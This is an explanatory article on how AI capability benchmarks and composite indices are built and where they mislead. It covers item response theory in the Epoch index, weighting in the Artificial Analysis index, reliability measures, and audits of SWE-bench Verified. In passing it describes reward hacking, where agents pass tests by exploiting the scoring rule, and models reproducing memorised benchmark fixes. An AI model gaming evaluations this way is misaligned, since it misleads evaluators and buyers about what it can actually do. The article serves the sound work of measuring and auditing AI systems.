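# AI capability benchmarks and real-world task demonstrations: what composite indices and coding scores miss

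## Benchmark scores and whole tasks: the two ways of finding out what a model can do

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of writing to produce text in response to text. Developers connect these models to other software so that they can search the web, edit files or run programs as well as answer questions. People who must choose among models, or who want to know how fast the technology is improving, have two kinds of evidence, benchmarks and demonstrations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare the results. A demonstration is a documented attempt by an AI system at one concrete task, run once or a few times.

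Most public rankings are based on benchmarks. Some use a composite index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Others use a coding test such as SWE-bench, in which a model must fix bugs in existing open-source programs. Both are convenient, but neither directly measures whether a given model will complete a given job, so readers have to infer it.

### Agents, harnesses and finished jobs

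A model can answer a question in one exchange, but booking a flight takes many. For tasks like this, developers use an agent, which is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Each action changes what the agent finds next, so an early mistake can spoil every later step.

The model cannot do this alone. It needs software that supplies instructions and tools, stores notes when the work outgrows what the model can read at once, and tries again after an error. This software is called the harness, or often the scaffold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one for long programming jobs. In it, one agent breaks a product specification into a list of tasks, then a second agent writes the features one at a time and leaves notes so that the next session can continue the work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, explains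 that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. This is true even when a ranking lists only the model's name.

An end-to-end task is a whole job that counts as done only if every necessary step has worked. The guide gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked". The task has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent that found the right flight, chose the right date and entered the right passenger, but never completed the purchase, has failed the task.

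Benchmark designers do not always count this way. Anthropic advises partial credit for tasks with several components, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Developers need to see that difference to track improvement. But the customer gets no refund in either case, so the average score can rise considerably without any more customers getting refunds.

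### Five levels of evaluation

Methods for testing a model range from quizzes to real jobs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) arrange these methods in five levels, from cheap and automatic to slow and laborious. They argue that evaluators need the laborious ones as models become too capable for the simple ones.

Question-and-answer tests are among the easiest to run, because a computer can mark them in moments, and they cover a lot of knowledge. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in an essay that users rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model, so these tests have low construct validity, meaning that they are poor measures of the ability they are said to measure. Open-ended chat tests are closer to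 ordinary use. WildBench takes difficult requests from real users and has the model write a full reply, though the conversations are short.

Agent tests scored by outcome give the model tools and a task. SWE-bench is one such test, scored by whether the repaired program passes its tests, regardless of how the agent repaired it. At the next level, evaluators also read the logs, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. METR, a research organisation, does this when it estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. From the logs, evaluators can learn that an agent failed because of a broken tool, or that it passed by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task. The tasks are still predefined, and the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment.

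In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long task in a real setting, a few times at most, and evaluators judge its work by reading the record of what it did. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers, stock and money.

The categories of evaluation overlap. Kapoor and colleagues sort evaluations by five features: whether the setting is live, how long and complex the tasks are, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and whether the result comes from the logs or from an average score. No single feature determines the category. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, can be classified differently depending on who grades it. OpenAI designed it for human experts to grade, which puts it near the open-world end of the range. Many published results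 come from GDPval-AA, which uses the same tasks but has a language model grade them. That makes it an agent test scored by outcome. Readers therefore need to know how a benchmark was run, as well as its name, to interpret a score.

Evaluations further along this range are more realistic but make agents harder to compare. Kapoor and colleagues warn that with only a few runs per agent, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between two agents, so open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They are still good evidence of what an agent can do.

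### Average, best and reliable performance

Suppose two agents take a test of 100 tasks and both score 50%. The first solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the others. The second solves any of the 100 on half of its attempts. A benchmark score based on one run per task doesn't show this difference. If both agents try every task ten times, the first will still have solved only 50 tasks, while the second will probably have solved all 100 at least once but none of them all ten times.

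Evaluators have two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds; pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%. Which of the three figures is most useful depends on the reader.

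The average, here 75%, is useful for comparing models over many tasks, and benchmarks measure it well. Anyone trying to anticipate what AI will soon be able to do needs the best case instead. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what an agent can do today only at great expense and under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common, so regulators and companies have more time to prepare if they learn of it early. Finding the best case takes elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget and harness. Too little effort produces a low score, and readers can't tell from the score alone that this is the cause. A single success shows that a task is possible, but if the chance of success is small, it is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish a success rate per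 dollar, or pass@k for a large *k*, beside the best result.

A company that wants to let an agent issue refunds unattended needs it to be reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The researchers tested the agents on GAIA, whose 165 tasks call for web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

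They measured consistency of outcome by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate over the five runs, and averaging across tasks. Five successes give a value of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. All the models, including the newest, scored modestly on this measure. A broader reliability score also covered whether an agent can handle a reworded instruction or a faulty tool, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over the 24 months, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

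Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. However, a model that fails a task five times out of five also scores a perfect 1 for consistency. The finding shows that size does not guarantee repeatable behaviour, but it does not by itself show that small models finish more jobs. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and the researchers acknowledge that another harness could give different results.

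How much reliability a user needs depends on whether someone checks the work before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads every change, but unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

Even as an average, a benchmark score can mislead, and by one argument it will often be too high. A benchmark needs a task with an exact description and an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning, a standard method of training current models, needs the same two things. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Kapoor and colleagues reason that a developer can therefore train for whatever an evaluator can specify precisely enough to test.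 Harbor, a widely used platform for running agent benchmarks, is also a platform for such training. Keeping the test problems secret helps only in part, since the practice problems may closely resemble them. Some test problems also leak, and they or near copies of them end up in the model's training data, a fault known as contamination.

Optimizing a model for a benchmark score can also make it less useful. On a multiple-choice medical exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a model gains by always guessing, but a doctor who wants help with a decision is better served by a model that indicates when its answer is uncertain.

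Benchmarks also leave out the vague instructions, forms, passwords and other people's decisions that come with real work, and a sandbox can imitate these only roughly. A model can score well on writing code without ever having to get a program through a review it does not control. These arguments suggest where scores may overstate what a model can do, but not by how much.

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do, partly because long tasks are expensive to run. An engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $1,000 for a trial in which an agent published an app in Apple's App Store. At $1,000 per task, running one model once through a 100-task benchmark would cost $100,000. Benchmark designers therefore keep tasks short and budgets small, and their benchmarks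 miss abilities that show only after long work.

Agents can also fail a benchmark task because of obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent shopping on a website may run into a limit on the number of requests or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to keep automated visitors out. In a real office, a colleague would solve the puzzle so the agent could continue. Nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks each time a new model appears, so the benchmark records a failure. An open-world evaluation can allow such help, but this makes it less clear how much of the success is due to the agent.

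Faults in the tests themselves can distort scores more than either. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic was testing its own model and made both changes before it reported the new score, so the published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

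Other benchmarks have similar faults. Earlier checks had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. All the models they tested were markedly more accurate on those. *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday computer tasks, compares 27 benchmarks and lists only seven others whose makers report that at least two people checked every task. Some makers may have done this without reporting it.

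Such errors can change how models rank, because they don't always affect every model's score equally. METR found tasks in its own collection where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

A buyer who looks up a model's index value and coding score therefore has two summaries of how it performed on other people's tasks, possibly in a different harness from hers and without help she might have given. How well can she predict from those two numbers whether the model will finish the particular job she has in mind?

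## How composite indices are built, and what the statistics of scores show

An index value is harder to trace back to what a model did than a coding score, which is the share of tasks the model solved. The index value also depends on which benchmarks its makers chose, how much weight they gave each one and how they put different kinds of scores on a common scale. Two widely quoted indices are built very differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a hidden ability from whatever scores exist for a model, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average over one set of tests that the company runs on every model.

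### Estimating a hidden ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, built its index because no single benchmark can compare models released several years apart. Old models score near zero on new tests, and new models score near 100% on old ones. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. The index is based on their solution, item response theory.

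Each model has one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The formula, as given in the critical essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Conversely, two models that score 88% and 27% on this benchmark must be three units apart.

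The slope determines how wide a range of models the benchmark can separate. With a slope of 3, a model one unit below the difficulty scores about 5% and a model one unit above it about 95%, so a modest improvement takes a model from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. Scores close to 0% or 100% carry little information about capability, whatever the slope. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 54% corresponds to 0.16 units of capability, but a rise from 95% to 99% corresponds to about 1.65 units, ten times as much. On a test of 100 questions, four wrongly graded answers could account for the whole rise from 95% to 99%.

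Models that take more than one benchmark allow the benchmarks to be compared on a single scale. Suppose, with invented numbers and every slope equal to 1, that model P takes only an easy test and scores 50%. Model Q scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 50%. Q's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units more difficult. R must then be three units more capable than P, although they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are unknown, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Adding a new benchmark can therefore change a model's estimated capability even when its own scores have not changed.

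The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, therefore leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. On the index's original scale, GPT-5 had a value of 2.7. A value therefore means nothing by itself, and a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

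Epoch AI takes scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and it requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value. It uses the first two sources partly because developers may report only flattering results. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index places those models too close to the commercial leaders. The index can also underrate specialised models, because a model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere may get a low value.

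### Averaging fixed tests: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis benchmarks models from all the large developers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, which dates from November 2026. The index is a weighted sum of scores on nine benchmarks, grouped into four categories that each carry a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | What earns credit |
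|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Simulated office projects: a rating that combines a checklist with comparisons against other models' work |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across business programs: share of objectives completed, or zero after a forbidden action |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers based on long professional documents: credit only if the answer meets every criterion |
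| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source programs: tests and a language-model judge, with zero for failing any essential check |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks done by typing commands to a computer: all tests must pass |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific tasks done the same way: all tests must pass |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Physics research problems: correct final answer |
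| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions: 10% for correct answers, 5% for avoiding false ones |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult academic questions: correct final answer |

Some of these rules require a complete result and others give partial credit, which can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 68.5% with partial credit on AutomationBench-AA when Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in version 4.3. It completed every objective without a forbidden action in only 41.6% of the workflows. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading Anthropic model, did so in 32.1%. Artificial Analysis publishes both measures, but the index uses the partial-credit one, so a reader who took that score as the share of finished jobs would overestimate Astra by 27 percentage points.

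AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which has no natural maximum. The company converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same gain. A benchmark's influence on the index thus depends on both its listed weight and how far apart the conversion places the models.

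The company also replaces the tests often. It released thirteen versions of the index between February 2025 and November 2026. Version 3.0 (September 2025) added tests of agents. Version 4.0 (January 2026) dropped a multiple-choice exam, competition mathematics and short programming puzzles, and added professional tasks, factual knowledge and physics research. Version 5.0 (October 2026) removed four benchmarks that had carried 35% of the weight in version 4.3. Frequent replacement keeps the tests difficult enough to separate the best models, but it means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly. The highest score was 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 on version 4.0, according to The Decoder's January 2026 news report *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

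Revisions to the index lowered Astra's score by eight points in about a week of September 2026, with no change to the model. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, gives Astra's scores as 61 on version 4.1.1, 55 on version 4.2 and 53 on version 4.3. Fable 5.1 scored 66, 57 and 53 on the same versions, so its five-point lead over Astra became a tie. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models no longer differed much, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench.

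New versions can also reverse the order of two models, so comparisons between models are safe only within one version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1 in August, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, led with 63, and Astra later scored 61 on that version. On version 4.3, Opus 5 scores 51 and Astra 53. Someone who compared Astra's new 53 with the old 63 for Opus 5 would think Astra was ten points behind, although it is two points ahead on version 4.3. Version 4.1.1 had itself raised scores slightly, mainly through better grading models.

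### The same value from opposite profiles

Even within one version, equal values can come from very different abilities. Here are two invented models, with the four categories weighted equally as in version 5.0.1:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Both rows add up to 200, so each model averages 50. A buyer who wants a model to process supplier invoices should probably try A, and a laboratory that wants help with data analysis should try B. The tie also depends on weighting the four categories equally. If knowledge work and general ability counted for 30% each and the other two categories for 20% each, A would score 51 and B would score 49.

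Real models also have uneven profiles. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on version 5.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, so the total is a poor guide to its performance in either knowledge work or science. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 with different strengths. Artificial Analysis found that Fable was better at AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, while Astra was better at command-line tasks and business workflows. Astra also cost less than half as much per task ($3.26 against $7.63), which the index value does not reflect.

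An index score can also rise because of abilities that a particular user does not need. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About two of those points came from a drop in its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers a factual question falsely when it should admit that it doesn't know. That rate fell from 92% to 51% and has a weight of 5% in the index. Nearly two more points came from a gain of 19 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%. But on GDPval-AA, the machine-graded collection of professional tasks, Astra scored about 45 rating points lower than its predecessor. A firm that upgraded for that kind of work because of the six-point rise might have been worse off.

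### Why one number works as well as it does

Few real models have profiles as opposed as those of the invented models, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two benchmarks. A value of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

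The Epoch index correlates even more strongly with the individual benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.90, partly because Epoch AI computes the index from those benchmarks. But the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so even a benchmark that contributes to the index can rank the models quite differently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes the analysis further with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The largest component held about half the variation, whereas unrelated benchmarks would have produced many components of similar size. All its weights were positive and fairly even, ranging among the main contributors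 from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it is reasonable to call this component general capability.

The calculation needs a complete table, and few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an average from the five most similar cases. This standard procedure may make the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are, because the filled-in scores follow patterns already in the table.

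Most of the remaining half looked like noise. When Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, only one more stood out, and only barely. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents: The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer) and the Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a video game). Its negative weights were on two tests of vision and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 had the lowest value.

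Because this component is uncorrelated with general capability, it measures a model's strength at agent tasks relative to its overall level. GPT-5's low value means that it did less well on agent tests than its other scores would suggest, not that it was bad at them. The Claude models did better than their other scores would suggest. A single number leaves out this difference, which matters to anyone who needs a model for a multi-step job.

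### The effect of comparing models from different years

The range of the models' release dates inflates all these correlations. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size predicts reading ability well, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but within one school class it predicts very little. Similarly, models from 2019 do badly at everything and models from 2025 do well at nearly everything, so a sample that covers both years will show a strong correlation between almost any two tests.

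Epoch AI acknowledges this. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. A test of reading long fiction covers only models released since December 2024, so their order is more likely to differ from their order on other tests. A buyer is choosing between models released within months of each other, so the median of 0.73 is probably too high for her purpose.

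Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the common component changes over time. He first took 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks and found that one component explained 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for people taking intelligence tests. He then used four benchmarks and grouped the models by release date. The share was 92% for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the seven from the following half-year, and 64% for the four after that. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models trained for long chains of reasoning, which outperformed other models by a wider margin in mathematics than in general knowledge.

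This result would be important if it held up, but the samples are tiny, and Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the largest component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. One unusual model could change the 64% figure substantially. Saturation may also matter, because once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance. This weakens the test's correlation with other tests even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before.

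### One ability, or many trained at once

The correlations do not show why models improve at so many things together. Epoch AI offers two explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many things at once.

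The two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a shipping company wants an agent to file customs declarations in an old program that no developer has thought about. If the deep explanation is correct, the model with the highest index value is likely to be the best at this too. If the contingent explanation is correct, the index mostly reflects how much work developers put into the tasks that benchmarks cover. A model with a high value may then fail at the declarations, while a lower-ranked model may succeed because its training happened to include something similar.

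The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on a range of language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent side, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also supports that side, since they would have less reason to buy it if general improvement were enough. However, training on that material might also improve performance elsewhere.

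A direct test would be to give models an unusual task that none had met in training and see whether the results followed the index. But outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract attention, and a collection of famous failures would make the contingent explanation look better than it is.

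Another possibility is that the common factor mostly measures size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, examined results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. Ordinary factor analysis, borrowed from research on human intelligence, produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Large models did better on most tests, so the method produced a factor that looked like ability but reflected size.

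Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, and these in turn produce its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this analysis. The structured model also fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did. It predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which describe the regular relation between an AI model's size and its performance.

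If an index value largely measures model size, a small model will get a low one almost regardless of its particular strengths. The thesis shows that a dominant factor in a score table need not be an ability. It cannot establish whether index values largely measure size among the leading commercial models, because developers rarely disclose those models' sizes.

### More than one axis

One response is to publish several scores. Epoch AI has separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with an overall score of 160.

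A more thorough method gives every model several capabilities and every benchmark a separate slope for each. The quantity inside the logistic function becomes a sum:

score = σ(*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + … − *D*).

Researchers have fitted a version of the Epoch index with four such axes, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The scores were too sparse to determine the axes by themselves, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the one before.

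Summing capabilities also lets a strong one make up for a weak one, which matters when predicting performance on whole jobs. On a benchmark that depends equally on reading documents and operating software, with both slopes at 1 and the difficulty at 0, a model with 3 for reading and −3 for software has a sum of 0 and a predicted score of 50%, the same as a model with 0 for both. But if a job requires success at both skills, and the two are independent, the uneven model succeeds with probability σ(3) × σ(−3), or about 4.5%, and the balanced model with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Extra axes make the uneven profile visible, but predicting whether the model will finish the job also requires knowing how the job combines the skills.

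### Capability has no natural unit

A more basic objection is that the size of a difference between index values has no clear meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* separates two steps, from a score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. Models usually keep the same order through both steps. If one pupil gets six out of ten in mathematics and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that he is 50% better.

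The logistic curve determines the sizes of the gaps in the Epoch index. It makes the distance from 27% to 50% one unit and from 27% to 88% three units, but the choice of curve is a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well. The essay treats this as a minor problem. Replacing every index value with the model's rank gives nearly the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97.

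A larger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers write tests that separate current systems. Progress could slow while new benchmarks become only slightly harder than the old ones but separate models over ever narrower ranges of ability. The narrowing could offset the slowdown, and the index might keep rising at its usual rate. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, which is only approximately true.

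The same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. The leading models' scores on the Epoch index have risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. When Epoch AI launched its index, it noted that five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

The same five-point gain on an index could therefore transform one job and make no difference to another. An autopilot that issues the right command 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the practical benefit comes from removing the last few errors. In scientific discovery, a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts may already be very valuable.

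### What a single number can predict

Defenders of composite indices can accept much of this criticism, because their main claim is about prediction. Epoch AI finds that the scores predicted by its one-number formula match the actual scores very closely across 39 benchmarks that are meant to measure different things. If models commonly had strengths as lopsided as the invented pair's, the predictions would be far off. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not suit every use but maintains that it is a more useful summary than any other available measure. The essay on units is pessimistic, but it still treats a higher score as some evidence of a better model.

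That is a good defence when the gap is wide. If one model scores 20 points above another on the same version of an index, a buyer who knows nothing else about them should expect it to do better at most jobs. But the accuracy Epoch AI reports is for reproducing benchmark scores, most of which are averages over many tasks, and much of it comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. The buyer has one job, and her shortlist will usually consist of models a few points apart. The general component is nearly equal for those models, so the result depends on what the index left out. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, have similar index scores but differ widely on one multi-step task. She will learn more from the benchmark in the index that most resembles her job, provided that its score measures what she thinks it does.

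## What a coding score counts: audits of SWE-bench and review by maintainers

If the buyer's job is programming, the closest benchmark is probably SWE-bench or one of its successors. A score of 80% means the model passed the tests that came with 80% of the bugs. The share it fixed may be higher or lower, because the tests can reject a correct repair or accept a poor one.

### From a bug report to a score

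Django, a free toolkit for building websites, used to accept usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Someone reported the fault in a short note, called an issue. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which in the programming language Python matches the end of a text but also the position just before a final line break. A developer replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, and submitted the change as a pull request. This is a proposal, made on the code-sharing site GitHub, to a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the program. They accepted, or "merged", the change.

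This episode is one task in SWE-bench. The model receives the issue and all of Django's code from before the fix, but not the fix itself or the tests. It must write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version. For this bug, such a test could submit a username with a line break at the end and expect Django to refuse it. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

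Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it was given, and 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the developer had edited.

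This method takes little work because the tests already exist, but developers wrote them to check their own changes. The tests can rely on the names a developer chose, or on which of several reasonable behaviours she picked, and someone fixing the same bug from the issue alone doesn't know these details.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models soon began routinely reporting their scores on it. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests.

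### Correct repairs that fail the tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a perfect programmer. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

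In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, produce diagrams that show the declared types of variables. The tests import `get_annotation`, a new function in the developer's solution that the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

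In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description left out. One task, for example, came from a pull request to sympy, a mathematics program, that fixed three faults in a root-finding function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure is a share of the tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tasks are likely to be over-represented among those. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, partly because the benchmark includes only changes that maintainers had merged. A merged change shows that the developer's solution was acceptable, but the tests may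 still reject other good solutions.

All these faults push scores down. If 16% of the tasks really were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 84%, only three points above the best model at the time.

### Fixes that the models had already seen

OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen benchmark tasks in training, which raises scores. Django's code, its release notes and the benchmark itself are all public, and developers train models on public code. To look for this contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach when they revealed nothing. Given only the identification number of the username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description, the change from `$` to `\Z` and the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word, and GPT-5.2 reconstructed a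 fix from half a sentence of the issue.

These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how much this helped their scores. One Django task suggests how it can help. Its tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI first became suspicious when this model solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them through lucky guesses, because a new function's name can sometimes be predicted from a project's conventions.

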